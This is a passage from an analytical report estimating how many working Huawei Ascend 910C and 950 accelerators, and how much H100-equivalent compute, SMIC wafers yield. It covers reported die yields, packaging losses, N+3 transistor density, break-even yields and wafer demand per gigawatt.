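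### What the reported yields measure

Four sets of yield figures for SMIC-made Ascends appeared within about six months. In November 2024, Reuters reported yields of 20% for the 910C and 50% for the 910B, according to Trivium China's *Huawei plans to push Ascend 910C into mass production in 2025* (2024). In February 2025, the Financial Times reported that the yield on Huawei's latest AI chips had risen from 20% to nearly 40% in about a year and that Huawei was aiming for 60%, according to TrendForce's *China Advances in AI Chips* (2025). The improvement made the Ascend line profitable for the first time. In March, CSIS's report put the share of fully functional dies at 20%. In May, TechNode reported that Vijay Rakesh, an analyst at Mizuho Securities, estimated the 910C's yield at around 30%.

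| Origin of the figure | Date | Chip | Yield | What counts as working |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reuters | November 2024 | 910C | 20% | Not specified |
| Reuters | November 2024 | 910B | 50% | Not specified |
| Financial Times | February 2025 | 910C | Nearly 40% | "Functional chips" |
| CSIS | March 2025 | 910C | 20% | Fully functional dies |
| Mizuho | May 2025 | 910C | About 30% | Not specified |

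These figures may not all measure the same thing. *Chiplet Actuary* calculates the overall yield of a conventional chip by multiplying the yields for wafers, dies, packaging and final testing. A press report that mentions only "yield" could mean any one of these four or their product. The Financial Times, as quoted by Wccftech, defined its figure as "the percentage of functional chips made on its production line". This definition leaves open whether a chip is a die or a finished accelerator, and whether a chip with a few dead cores counts as functional.

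The difference between 20% and nearly 40% could come entirely from whether dies with some dead cores are counted. In the salvage example above, Huawei could sell 38% of the dies on a wafer where 20% are flawless. CSIS's 20% leaves out partly working dies, so CSIS and the Financial Times could have been describing the same wafers. However, the Financial Times also reported a doubling over time, so SMIC's process must have improved unless the newspaper's sources changed their definition.

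Packaging losses could explain Mizuho's lower estimate. If 40% of dies are good and 75% of assembled accelerators work, 30% of all dies end up in a working accelerator, which matches Mizuho's figure. This may be a coincidence, since TechNode doesn't say how Mizuho arrived at its number. If the Financial Times figure already included packaging losses, the die yield would be about 53%, closer to Huawei's target.

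The Reuters pair is the hardest to interpret, because the 910B and 910C use dies of the same size. The 910C figure may have counted whole packages. If 50% of dies work, 25% of random pairs contain two good ones, and a 75% packaging yield reduces that to 19%. But Huawei would get this result only if it assembled dies without testing them first, which would waste a lot of good silicon and memory. Or SMIC may have made the two chips on different processes. Tom's Hardware puts the 910B on N+1, but CSET believes it was made on N+2, the process used for the 910C.

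Because many 910C dies came from TSMC, a yield for finished 910Cs would also partly reflect TSMC's work, and probably flatter SMIC's.

The central case assumes that Huawei could sell nearly 40% of the dies SMIC made, which is the most natural reading of the Financial Times report. The low case uses the 20% from CSIS and treats every imperfect die as worthless, which is too harsh if Huawei sells dies with dead cores. The high case assumes that Huawei has reached its 60% target. Tsai and Li describe 60% as the industry norm in *Huawei Ascend 910C reportedly hits 40% yield, turns profitable*, and Epoch AI's model of Western AI chips uses typical die yields of 50–85% for advanced processes, with larger dies at the lower end. All these reports about the 910C date from May 2025 or earlier, and SMIC has had time to improve N+2 since then, so the actual N+2 yield in late 2026 is more likely to be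 above the central case than below it.

### Why a smaller die gives more working silicon

Rearranging the Poisson formula gives the defect density in each case as D = −ln(Y)/A. For the central case, −ln(0.4) is 0.916, and dividing by 6.656 cm² gives 0.14 defects per square centimetre. The yield of a 4 cm² die at that density is e^(−0.55), or 58%.

| Case | Defects per cm² | Yield, 665 mm² die | Good dies, out of 80 | Yield, 400 mm² die | Good dies, out of 143 |
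|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.24 | 20% | 16 | 38% | 54 |
| Central | 0.14 | 40% | 32 | 58% | 82 |
| High | 0.08 | 60% | 48 | 74% | 105 |

In the central and high cases, these are effective defect densities, which leave out defects that only disable a core, because the yields include salvaged dies. The true densities are higher. The effective densities apply to the 950 only if Huawei can salvage about the same share of its dies. That seems reasonable, since Huawei tolerates up to 5 dead cores out of 25 on the 910B and up to 8 out of 36 on the 950.

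A wafer of 950s yields more good silicon than a wafer of 910Cs, as well as more good dies. In the central case, the 82 good 950 dies have a combined area of 32,800 mm², 54% more than the roughly 21,300 mm² of the 32 good 910C dies. A little of the gain comes from geometry, since smaller rectangles fill a circle better and the 143 smaller dies cover 7% more area than the 80 larger ones. The rest comes from yield. At the central defect density, the 80 larger dies have about 73 fatal defects among them. If these are scattered at random, 32 dies have none, 29 have one and 19 have more than one. Each failed 910C die wastes 665 mm² of silicon, most of it free of defects, while each failed 950 die wastes only 400 mm².

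Shrinking the die helps most when the process is poor. It doubles the area of working silicon in the low case but raises it by only about 31% in the high case. Smaller dies therefore make more sense for Huawei than for Nvidia, which uses dies near the printable limit. TechInsights' *The $100 Billion Question* identifies smaller dies with advanced packaging as China's route to reasonable yields and large volumes. However, the designer has to join more dies to get the same amount of silicon into each accelerator.

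If defects cluster, the small die's advantage shrinks a little. With an α of 2 and the same large-die yields, the small die would yield 33%, 55% and 72% in the three cases. Uncertainty about SMIC's actual yield affects the result far more than the choice of model.

### The newer process

The reported yields come from N+2 (or possibly N+1 for the 910B), but SMIC makes the 950 on N+3. The figures for the 400 mm² die so far assume that N+3 has no more defects than N+2, and there are good reasons to doubt that. Tom's Hardware quotes Rajesh Krishnamurthy of TechInsights, who expects N+3 to face "significant yield challenges" because of its very fine wiring. Ahmad and Wagner found physical signs of difficulty in their teardown. The trenches that hold the finest wires, which need two rounds of pattern doubling, narrow towards the bottom more than those in the layers above. Some narrowing is intentional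 because it helps copper fill the trench, but they attribute its extent partly to the tight spacing.

If N+3 has 50% more defects than the central case assumes, the 950 die would yield 44% instead of 58%, and a wafer would give 62 good dies instead of 82. Because Huawei chose a smaller die for the 950, defect density could rise by almost 80% before a wafer of 950 dies had as little working silicon as a wafer of 910C dies at a 40% yield.

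The Kirin 9030, a phone chip also made on N+3, provides another test of the assumption. Its die measures about 140 mm². Under the Poisson model, a 58% yield for the 950 die implies an 82% yield for the phone die, which is near the top of Epoch AI's range for advanced processes in general. A phone yield of 70% would imply only 36% for the 950, slightly below the low case. The central case is therefore fairly optimistic for N+3, at least during the first year of large-die production.

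The available figures for SMIC's "5 nm" yield are too weak to settle the matter. Wccftech's *SMIC’s Current 5nm Yields Rumored To Be In The 60-70 Percent Range* (2025) reports a tipster's claim, which others disputed. SemiWiki's *China's largest foundry SMIC to start full-scale 5nm operation next year*, a forum copy of a press report from before production began, gives an expected yield of around 30%. Neither figure means much without a die size. If the first referred to a phone chip and the second to a die the size of the 950's, they would agree almost exactly, since a process that yields 65% on 140 mm² yields 29% on 400 mm². A wafer would then give about 41 good 950 dies, half as many as in the central case.

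## What is lost when dies are packaged into accelerators

In the central case, a wafer yields 32 good 910C dies, enough for 16 packages, of which about 12 work. Packaging loses a smaller share than die production does, but each packaging failure destroys good parts.

### From finished wafer to finished package

SJ Semiconductor is one of mainland China's largest makers of packages with silicon interposers. Its half-year report for 2026 defines most of the steps, which usually run in this order:

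1. The packaging firm covers the finished wafer with tiny metal bumps that will later carry power and signals. SJ Semiconductor can place them 20 micrometres apart, with several hundred thousand on one die. A tester touches every die with fine needles, checks its voltages, currents, timing and functions, and records which dies work.
2. The firm cuts the wafer into dies and sets the bad ones aside. Epoch AI allows one to four weeks for testing and cutting.
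3. A machine places good compute dies and HBM stacks on a second wafer, which holds a grid of interposers. These contain only wiring and vertical holes filled with copper, so they don't need SMIC's most advanced lines.
4. The firm grinds the back of the interposer wafer until the copper shows, cuts the wafer into modules and solders each module to a substrate, a small organic circuit board. Thin silicon cracks easily, and large modules warp because their materials expand at different rates when heated.
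5. The finished package goes through a final test under power. SJ Semiconductor is developing equipment to test packages that draw up to 1,200 watts.

Epoch AI allows about eight weeks for everything after cutting.

The 910C reportedly has two silicon interposers instead of one, connected by an organic substrate. This description comes from the analyst Lennart Heim, cited in TrendForce's *Huawei’s Ascend 910C Takes on NVIDIA as China’s AI Race Heats Up* (2025). The 910C has twice the HBM of the 910B, according to xpu.pub's *Huawei Ascend 910* (2025), and therefore eight stacks instead of four. Two small interposers are easier to make than one large one, but signals between the compute dies have to cross the substrate, whose wiring is much coarser than silicon's.

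The construction of the 950 is less certain. According to Epoch AI, a purported image of the 950PR shows two compute dies in the centre, with what appear to be input/output (I/O) dies on either side. The memory modules sit too far from the compute dies to be HBM, whereas the 950DT has four HBM stacks. The wafer formula counts only compute dies, so if SMIC also makes the I/O dies on N+3, the 950 needs more N+3 wafers than the formula gives. An older process is more likely, because I/O circuits gain little from smaller transistors.

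### Why packaging firms test dies first

A two-die package works only if both dies do. Suppose a wafer has N gross dies and a die yield of Y. A firm that joins only dies that pass testing gets N × Y ÷ 2 good pairs. A firm that joins untested dies builds N ÷ 2 pairs, but only a share Y² of them have two good dies, so it gets N × Y² ÷ 2 good pairs. At a 40% yield, that is 60% fewer good pairs than it would get with testing.

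The table applies this to one wafer in the central case, with a packaging yield of 75%. The 950's memory figures are those of the 950DT.

| Chip and method | Packages assembled | With two good dies | Working accelerators | HBM stacks used per working accelerator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 910C, tested dies | 16 | 16 | 12 | 11 |
| 910C, untested dies | 40 | 6 | 5 | 67 |
| 950, tested dies | 41 | 41 | 31 | 5 |
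| 950, untested dies | 71 | 24 | 18 | 16 |

The waste of memory is even worse than the waste of silicon. A company short of HBM would be unlikely to use 67 stacks to get one working 910C.

Testing also shows how many cores work on each die, so Huawei can pair dies to reach one of the core counts it sells. But wafer tests miss some faults, especially those that appear only at full speed and power. If 5% of the dies that pass are bad, about 10% of pairs will contain at least one bad die. Faulty memory causes additional losses. If 1% of HBM stacks are bad, about 8% of 910Cs will have at least one bad stack. Packaging yield is therefore reduced by bad parts that earlier tests missed, as well as by damage during assembly.

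### How many packages fail

CSIS's figure of about 75% for the 910C comes from unnamed industry sources and dates from March 2025. Epoch AI's estimate of Huawei's 2026 production assumes 80% for the 910B and 910C, but a modelling assumption is weak evidence of improvement.

TSMC does much better. Its packaging process is called CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate), and Epoch AI assumes yields of 95–99% for the mature version, CoWoS-S. Nvidia's Blackwell uses a newer version, CoWoS-L, which had lower yields until a mask change fixed the problem in late 2024. Epoch AI still puts its yield below that of CoWoS-S because it is more complex. So even TSMC needed time to learn to package a new multi-die design. The high case assumes that Huawei's suppliers reach 90%, which is still below TSMC's mature process.

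A small difference in reliability per component is enough to explain the gap. The 910C's main components are two compute dies and eight HBM stacks. If each of the ten is attached successfully with probability p, and failures are independent, the package works with probability p¹⁰. A packaging yield of 75% then requires a success rate of 97.2% per component, and a yield of 95% requires 99.5%. At 97.2%, a 950DT with two compute dies, four HBM stacks and two I/O dies would have a packaging yield of 79%, slightly above the 910C's 75% because it has fewer parts. However, the 950DT may need a larger interposer, which would be harder to handle. The low, central and high cases use the same packaging yields for both chips.

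At a packaging yield of 75%, a firm has to assemble 133,333 910Cs to get 100,000 that work. The 33,333 failures destroy about 67,000 good dies and 267,000 HBM stacks. In the central case, SMIC would need about 8,300 wafers for the whole batch, and the dies from about 2,100 of them would go into packages that fail. Each failure will become more expensive as packages hold more dies and memory.

Huawei might avoid some of this loss by testing the two halves of a 910C before mounting them on the substrate. Suppose all the failures occur when the halves are made, and 86.6% of halves work. Two halves picked at random then have a 75% chance of both working, which matches CSIS's figure. Rejecting bad halves before joining them would raise the output of a central-case wafer from 12 accelerators to almost 14. Whether Huawei's suppliers do this is unknown.

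Recovering parts from a failed package is harder. SemiAnalysis describes Chinese companies removing HBM from imported packages, but believes the exporters deliberately used weak, low-temperature solder to make removal easy. An accelerator needs joints that last for years in a hot server.

Some production estimates leave out packaging losses. SemiAnalysis says the 2.9 million dies Huawei obtained from TSMC were enough for 800,000 910Bs and 1.05 million 910Cs, which would use every die. If 75% of each product survived packaging, the same dies would yield 600,000 910Bs and about 790,000 910Cs. Its memory figure has the same problem, because Huawei's 13 million HBM stacks would be enough for 1.6 million 910Cs only if no package failed. At 75% yield, they would be enough for 1.2 million.

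### Whether packaging capacity limits Chinese output

Packaging was a bottleneck for Western AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon used 98–99% of TSMC's CoWoS capacity in late 2024 and early 2025. TSMC then expanded capacity to between 65,000 and 75,000 interposer wafers a month by the end of 2025, and the four companies' share fell to about 85%.

Comparable figures for China are scarce, so the question has to be approached from the demand side, starting with the number of packages that fit on an interposer wafer. For Western chips, Epoch AI estimates the size of the interposer from the layout of the compute dies and the 11 × 11 mm HBM stacks on top of it. The same method gives rough sizes for the Ascends. Half a 910C, with two HBM stacks on each side of the compute die, needs about 45 × 33 mm. The 950DT, with two square compute dies and two stacks above and two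 below, needs about 41 × 42 mm, or perhaps 57 × 42 mm if the I/O dies sit on the interposer too. All three sizes are within SJ Semiconductor's limit for silicon interposers, which is about three times the largest area a scanner can expose at once. The gross-die formula then gives the number per wafer.

| Accelerator | Interposers per wafer | Accelerators per interposer wafer | Working accelerators per 1,000 interposer wafers, at 75% |
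|---|---|---|---|
| 910C (two interposers) | 30 | 15 | 11,250 |
| 950DT, I/O dies elsewhere | 25 | 25 | 18,750 |
| 950DT, I/O dies on the interposer | 16 | 16 | 12,000 |

If the 950PR needs the same interposer area as the 950DT, Huawei's expected 2026 output of 430,000 910Cs and 1.07 million 950s would take roughly 8,000 to 11,000 interposer wafers a month. That is about a tenth of the 90,000 to 110,000 a month that Epoch AI expects TSMC to reach by the end of 2026. But the 950PR may not need a silicon interposer for its memory. If Huawei also joins the 950PR's compute dies in some other way, the total falls to about 5,000 a month.

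SJ Semiconductor's revenue gives a rough idea of how much of this packaging a single Chinese firm could handle. The Star's *Why SJ Semiconductor matters in China's race to build home-grown AI chips* (2026) reports that the firm's multi-die packaging business grew from 5.3% of revenue in 2022 to more than 56% by mid-2025. In the first half of 2026, the business brought in about 1.83 billion yuan (roughly $260 million). At the $12,000 per wafer that Epoch AI assumes for CoWoS-S, this would correspond to about 3,600 interposer wafers a month, enough for 40,000 to 68,000 working Ascends, compared with Huawei's expected average output of 125,000 a month. The estimate could be too low if SJ Semiconductor charges less than TSMC, or too high because its multi-die business also includes products other than AI accelerators.

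If the estimate is roughly right, Huawei needs several packaging suppliers. The most obvious candidates are JCET, Tongfu and Huatian, which Epoch AI names as examples of China's long experience in packaging. Huawei may also have access to lines run by close partners. Without wafer figures for any of these, we cannot calculate a national total.

*JCET's US$1.1bn expansion shows where China's AI chip crunch is moving* (Li, 2026) describes the bottleneck for Chinese AI chips as shifting to advanced packaging and testing. SJ Semiconductor reports tight supplies of the core materials for multi-die packages, and its revenue from those packages rose only 2.6% in the year to the first half of 2026. Over roughly the same period, Huawei's Ascend output was on course to nearly double. Either most of the additional Ascends went to other packaging firms, or they came too late to show up in SJ Semiconductor's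 results.

The industry is responding with new plants. SJ Semiconductor began building a 9.8 billion yuan expansion in Jiangyin in May 2026 and a 10 billion yuan plant for stacked chips in Shanghai in June. JCET is investing 7.8 billion yuan in a Shanghai plant that will package AI chips and memory (Li, *Chinese chip packaging giant JCET plans US$1.1b AI chip packaging plant*, 2026). Smaller packaging houses and startups are also moving into advanced packaging (Li, *20 of China's OSATs push into advanced packaging amid EUV curbs*, 2026). These projects will add little output in 2026 because new plants take time to equip.

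Export controls hinder packaging less than chipmaking, but they still matter. Epoch AI reviewed the tools for stacking chips and found no controls on the machines that cut and bond wafers, but it did find them on the tools that fill vertical holes with copper and on some of those that etch the holes. Silicon interposers need such holes too. Packaging could hold back Ascend production for a few quarters, but China can probably expand packaging capacity more easily than SMIC's advanced lines. Epoch AI assumes in its forecast that HBM will remain the tighter limit through 2028.

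### Finished accelerators per wafer

Because the packaging firm tests dies first, the number of working accelerators per compute wafer is half the number of good dies times the packaging yield.

| Case | Packaging yield | Good 910C dies | Working 910Cs per wafer | Good 950 dies | Working 950s per wafer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 75% | 16 | 6 | 54 | 20 |
| Central | 75% | 32 | 12 | 82 | 31 |
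| High | 90% | 48 | 22 | 105 | 47 |

These figures are for wafers that reach the end of the production line.

A packaging yield of 95%, the lower end of TSMC's mature range, would raise the central case from 12 to 15 working 910Cs per wafer and from 31 to 39 working 950s, without any improvement at SMIC. If N+3 has 50% more defects than N+2, the central case for the 950 would fall from 31 to 23 per wafer.

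## How much compute one wafer yields at 7 nm, 5 nm and 3 nm

The compute one wafer supplies is the number of working accelerators it yields times each accelerator's H100e rating. In the central case, a wafer of Ascend 910Cs supplies 9.6 H100e (12 × 0.8) and one of Ascend 950s supplies 15.5 (31 × 0.5). A wafer of Nvidia H100s supplies about 37.

The H100 figure comes from the same arithmetic. The chip has a single 814 mm² compute die, and the gross-die formula gives 63 per wafer. *A Comparison of the Cerebras Wafer-Scale Integration Technology with Nvidia GPU-based Systems* (2025) uses 72, but that many dies of this size don't fit on a wafer in a regular grid. Epoch AI models the yield of Blackwell's dies, which are about the same size and made on a closely related TSMC process, as 40–70%, with 60% most likely. At 60% yield, and with 97% of packages working, a wafer gives 37 H100s. The Cerebras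 comparison assumes about 0.1 defects per square centimetre, and under the Poisson model that would leave 44% of H100 dies free of defects. The 60% figure therefore makes most sense if it includes salvaged dies.

Rubin, the generation after Blackwell, uses N3P, one of TSMC's 3 nm processes. Epoch AI puts its peak at 35 PFLOPS in FP4. If its FP8 rate is half that, one Rubin equals 8.8 H100e. This fits Nvidia's expected 2026 average of 3.9 H100e per chip if roughly a fifth of the chips are Rubins and the rest are Blackwells at about 2.5 each. The table assumes that Rubin, like Blackwell, has two compute dies of about 800 mm², with a die yield of 60% and a packaging yield of 80%, the middle of Epoch AI's range for Blackwell.

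| Chip | Process | Working accelerators per wafer | H100e each | H100e per wafer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910C | SMIC N+2 | 12 (6–22) | 0.8 | 9.6 (4.8–17) |
| Ascend 950 | SMIC N+3 | 31 (20–47) | 0.5 | 15.5 (10–24) |
| H100 | TSMC 5 nm-class | 37 (24–44) | 1.0 | 37 (24–44) |
| Blackwell | TSMC 5 nm-class | 16 (8–22) | 2.5 | 39 (21–54) |
| Rubin, compute dies only | TSMC N3P | 16 (8–22) | 8.8 | 137 (74–190) |
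| Rubin, from SemiAnalysis' wafer counts | TSMC N3P | 6.4 | 8.8 | 57 |

The two Rubin rows differ by a factor of 2.4. *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026) is the source of the lower one. It forecasts that smartphone chips will use 437,000 of TSMC's 3 nm wafers in 2026 and calculates that a quarter of those wafers could make about 0.7 million more Rubins, or 6.4 per wafer. If the wafers held only compute dies, this would mean that only about 20% of the dies end up in a working Rubin, compared with the 48% assumed above. The estimate probably also includes Rubin's host processors and network switches, which use 3 nm wafers too. If they take half of the silicon, the share of compute dies that end up in a working Rubin rises to a plausible 40%. The higher row is the fairer comparison with the Ascend figures, which also count only compute dies, but it depends on an assumed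 die size and on yields from an older process.

### What accounts for the gap

A wafer of 950s supplies more compute than a wafer of 910Cs almost entirely because the 950's dies are smaller. In the central case, the 950 wafer has 54% more working silicon, but each square millimetre of that silicon supplies only about 4% more H100e, even though N+3 packs transistors more densely than N+2. Huawei used some of the extra transistors for other things, including, according to Epoch AI, hardware that supports the programming model behind Nvidia's CUDA software.

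Several properties of the 950 contribute to its difference from the H100. The next table shows the effect of each by changing one at a time and holding the rest at their central values.

| Change to the 950 | H100e per wafer | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.5 | – |
| Transistor density of TSMC's 5 nm process (138 million per mm² instead of 113 million) | 18.8 | +22% |
| The H100's packaging yield (97% instead of 75%) | 20.0 | +29% |
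| The H100's defect density (0.06 per cm² instead of 0.14) | 20.8 | +35% |
| The H100's arithmetic per transistor | 25.0 | +62% |
| The H100's die size (814 mm² instead of 400 mm²) | 7.9 | −49% |

The first four changes together would give 53 H100e per wafer. The H100 reaches only 37 because its die is large. A die that large would halve the 950's output at SMIC's defect density.

Arithmetic per transistor is the largest single factor. The table's figure for it is the difference in peak speed left after accounting for area and density. Chip design explains much of that difference, but so do clock speed and power, which depend partly on the process. In their N+3 teardown, Ahmad and Wagner found that Apple's low-power core was 20% faster than Huawei's fastest core on integer work while drawing 1 W, compared with 4.5 W for the Huawei core. They attribute the gap to both SMIC's process and Huawei's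 core designs.

Comparing Nvidia's A100 and H100 suggests how much design can add. SemiAnalysis puts both chips at roughly 800 mm² or more. The A100, made on a 7 nm process, peaks at 312 TFLOPS in 16-bit work, and the H100 gets 3.2 times as much from about the same area. Density rose only about 1.3-fold from TSMC's N6 to its 5 nm process, and somewhat more from the original 7 nm process, so most of the improvement must have come from elsewhere. A chip made on a 7 nm-class process can also exceed the A100's level, since the 910C already gets about 50% more 16-bit arithmetic from each square millimetre.

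Density explains more of the difference for Rubin, but still less than half. N3P has 224 million transistors per square millimetre, about twice as many as N+3. If the 950 had that density and nothing else changed, it would yield 31 H100e per wafer, less than a wafer of H100s. On the assumed die area, Rubin does about 8.8 times as much 8-bit arithmetic per square millimetre as the 950, so a factor of 4.5 remains after accounting for density.

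Peak arithmetic also understates how much chip design improves performance in actual use. In the podcast interview *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, Patel puts the difference between Hopper (the H100's generation) and Blackwell at about 20-fold for serving large models such as DeepSeek's at 100 tokens a second. TSMC makes both on the same class of process, and a wafer of either yields nearly the same H100e. Patel attributes much of the gap to communication, because moving data within a chip is at least ten times as fast as moving it between chips.

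### Whether N+3 is a 5 nm process

N+3's measured density puts it in the 7 nm class. Ahmad and Wagner cut thin slices from a Kirin 9030 phone processor and photographed them with an electron microscope from two directions, across the transistor fins and across the gates. They did the same with a MediaTek phone chip made on TSMC's N6.

Two of the dimensions largely determine how many transistors fit in an area. Gate pitch is the distance from one transistor gate to the next, and cell height is the height of the rows in which designers place logic circuits. Both processes have a gate pitch of 57 nm, but the cell height is 228 nm on N+3 and 240 nm on N6. Ahmad and Wagner calculated density from the area of two standard circuits, weighting a simple logic gate at 60% and a flip-flop, which stores one bit, at 40%. They found that N+3 is 5% denser than N6, which matches the difference in cell height.

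SMIC achieved this density partly through layout. Each transistor in the N+3 cells has only two fins, neighbouring cells share a single narrow isolation gap, and the electrical contact sits on top of the active part of the gate rather than beside it. N6 uses the first two techniques but not the third.

TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025) had reached the same conclusion six months earlier in an independent teardown. It described N+3 as a scaled version of SMIC's 7 nm-class technology that is significantly less scaled than TSMC's and Samsung's 5 nm processes, so neither teardown supports the 5 nm label.

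Huawei apparently uses a more generous method of counting transistors, so its published densities aren't comparable with the ones here. Its roadmap lists the 2025 Kirin at 155 million transistors per square millimetre, according to Epoch AI, which would exceed the density of TSMC's 5 nm process and is 37% above the measured density of N+3. The gap is about the same for 2031, when Huawei's target is 400 million and Ahmad and Wagner's normalised figure is 295 million.

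| Process | Million transistors per mm² | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| SMIC N+2 | 93 | Calculated from its dimensions |
| TSMC N6 | 108 | Measured |
| SMIC N+3 | 113 | Measured |
| SMIC N+4 | 137–138 | Projected |
| TSMC 5 nm | About 138 | Published comparison |
| TSMC N3P | 224 | Epoch AI's figure |

Ahmad and Wagner project the N+4 density by assuming a gate pitch of 54 nm and a cell height of 198 nm. Epoch AI gives almost the same density and expects the Ascend 970 to be the first Ascend chip made on N+4, in late 2028. Until then, Ascend chips planned for a SMIC "5 nm" process would in practice use N+3.

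### When a denser process saves wafers

A denser process shrinks the die, but it usually also starts with more defects per square centimetre, and the two effects can cancel. It needs fewer wafers only if its die yield exceeds the break-even yield:

**break-even yield = old yield × old gross dies per wafer ÷ new gross dies per wafer**

N+2 has a cell height of 252 nm and a gate pitch of about 63 nm, so a cell takes up 22% more area than on N+3. A 950 compute die, 400 mm² on N+3, would measure about 489 mm² on N+2 if everything on it scaled equally. That is a fair approximation, since Ahmad and Wagner found that most of the Kirin's processor cores shrank by 21–22% and its memory blocks by 17–19%. A wafer would hold 114 of the larger dies or 143 of the smaller ones. In the central case, 51% of the larger dies would work, so N+3 would need a yield of 51% × 114 ÷ 143, or 41%, to break even with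 N+2 on working dies per wafer.

| Case | Yield on N+2 (489 mm²) | Yield on N+3 (400 mm²) with equal defect density | Break-even yield on N+3 | Break-even with 20% more machine time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 31% | 38% | 25% | 29% |
| Central | 51% | 58% | 41% | 49% |
| High | 69% | 74% | 55% | 66% |

In the central case, N+3 could have up to 63% more defects per square centimetre than N+2 without needing more wafers for the same chip. The margin is 45% in the low case and about 95% in the high case, so a fab with a poor process can tolerate a smaller percentage increase in defects when it moves to a harder one.

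The last column allows for N+3's extra patterning. N+3's finest wiring needs two rounds of pattern doubling, whereas N+2's, at about 40 nm, could be made with one. Assuming each N+3 wafer therefore occupies the fab's scarcest machines for 20% longer, the number of wafers per accelerator stays the same, but the fab can start fewer wafers. The yield needed for the denser process to increase output is then a fifth higher. TechInsights' *HiSilicon Kirin 9030 Pro Process Flow Analysis* reconstructs every mask in the N+3 process, which would help to replace the assumption with an estimate, but TechInsights sells those details to subscribers.

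More defects and longer machine time can together make N+3 a poor choice. In the central case, the 950's die would have a 44% yield with 50% more defects. That is above the 41% break-even yield for wafer use, so N+3 would still save a few wafers. But if each wafer also takes 20% more machine time, N+3 would need a 49% yield to match the current output of a fully occupied line, so it wouldn't increase output. In the low case, N+3 with 50% more defects would need more wafers even without the extra machine time.

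On N+4, the 950's die would shrink to about 329 mm². If N+3 yields 58%, N+4 would need to yield 46% to produce as many good dies per wafer. Ahmad and Wagner expect one more wiring layer, and possibly two, to need fourfold patterning, which would make breaking even harder than it is for N+3.

TSMC's first 3 nm process, N3B, had yield problems and cost too much for the density it offered, according to Chiam and colleagues. SemiAnalysis says these problems are why Nvidia kept Blackwell on the older process and doubled the silicon in each chip instead. Customers adopted 3 nm more widely after TSMC introduced N3E, a relaxed version with far fewer EUV layers. So even a chipmaker with excellent equipment can find that the older process gives more compute for the money, and SMIC has less equipment with which to fix a difficult process.

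### Wafers per gigawatt

Outside China, companies often plan AI capacity in gigawatts of data-centre power. Patel estimates that a gigawatt of Rubin systems takes about 55,000 wafers of 3 nm logic, 6,000 of 5 nm logic and 170,000 of DRAM. Each 3 nm wafer has about 70 lithography layers, about 20 of which use EUV light. The 3 nm wafers alone need 1.1 million EUV exposures, and the 5 nm and memory wafers raise the total to about 2 million. An EUV machine that exposes 75 wafers an hour and runs 90% of the time makes about 590,000 exposures a year, so producing the chips for one gigawatt a year takes about three and a half machines.

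At 6.4 Rubins per wafer, 55,000 wafers would make about 350,000 chips, so a gigawatt would supply 2.8 kW per chip. SpaceX's Colossus 2 uses between 2.2 and 2.8 kW per Nvidia chip, depending on which of Epoch AI's power estimates is right. If all 55,000 wafers held compute dies and each yielded 16 working Rubins, there would be about 860,000 chips, and a gigawatt would supply only 1.2 kW per chip, which is far too little. Patel's wafer count therefore seems to include the supporting chips. However, his count isn't independent of the 6.4 figure, because he founded SemiAnalysis, which also published the estimate by Chiam and colleagues.

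A gigawatt of Ascends needs fewer logic wafers but supplies much less compute. Huawei's Horinger campus, with 104,000 H100e on 286 MW, scales to roughly 360,000 H100e per gigawatt. Supplying all of that with 910Cs would take SMIC about 38,000 wafers in the central case. The 350,000 Rubins supply about 3.1 million H100e, more than eight times as much. Wafers per gigawatt is useful for planning Nvidia systems, but it understates the difficulty of SMIC's task when applied to Ascends.

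### How much of TSMC's output AI chips use

Epoch AI has published two estimates, about 10% and about 12%, of the share of advanced logic wafers that went to the four largest US designers of AI chips (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) in 2025. Both count wafers from the 3 nm and 5 nm families. They differ mainly because they measure supply over different periods.

The 10% estimate assumes that TSMC completes a logic wafer about 10 weeks before the finished chip ships. It compares demand with supply in each quarter, and its supply figures for 2025 total 3.83 million wafers. The 12% estimate assumes a lag of 16 weeks, so it compares chips shipped in 2025 with wafers made between about September 2024 and August 2025. Because TSMC's output was growing fast, it made only 3.2–3.5 million wafers in that earlier period. Ten per cent of 3.83 million is 383,000 wafers, which would be 11.3% of the smaller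 total. Rounding and different treatment of unsold stock could account for the remaining difference.

The four companies used roughly 380,000 to 410,000 advanced wafers that year, or 32,000 to 34,000 a month. Phone and computer chips used most of the rest, and Epoch AI thinks Apple alone probably used more 3 nm wafers than all four combined. Western AI companies could expand by outbidding other customers for existing wafers, though packaging and memory were scarcer than wafers at the time.

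That slack is disappearing. Chiam and colleagues expect AI to take just under 60% of TSMC's 3 nm output in 2026 and 86% in 2027. Their estimates are higher partly because they exclude 5 nm wafers and include host processors and networking chips, but mainly because Nvidia, Google and Amazon are moving their accelerators to 3 nm.

### Host processors, switches and input-output dies

An AI server also needs general-purpose processors to run the operating system and feed data to the accelerators, and switch chips to connect them. If SMIC makes these on its advanced lines, they compete with the Ascends for wafers.

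Huawei's newest server processor, the Kunpeng 930, has compute dies of about 252 mm² and an input-output (I/O) die of about 312 mm², according to Zuhair's *Teardown Reveals Huawei’s Fastest Server Chip, the Kunpeng 930*. The article mentions four compute dies, but 40 cores on each and 120 in total imply three. TrendForce's *Huawei’s 5nm Kunpeng 930 Leak Raises Big Question* (2025) states that the compute dies reportedly come from TSMC's 5 nm process and the I/O die from an older SMIC process, possibly 14 nm. Huawei lost access to TSMC in late 2020, so it would probably need SMIC's wafers to supply such processors in large numbers.

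On N+3, each Kunpeng compute die would grow to about 307 mm² because of the lower transistor density. At the central defect density, a wafer would give 126 good dies, enough for 42 processors, of which 38 would work at an assumed packaging yield of 90%. The table includes two ratios of processors to accelerators, which are also assumptions.

| Supporting chips | Assumption | Extra N+3 wafers per 100 wafers of 950 compute dies |
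|---|---|---|
| Host processors | One for every four accelerators | 20 |
| Host processors | One for every two accelerators | 41 |
| Switches | One 400 mm² die for every eight accelerators | 5 |
| I/O dies | Two 168 mm² dies per accelerator, on N+3 | 28 |
| I/O dies | On an older process | 0 |

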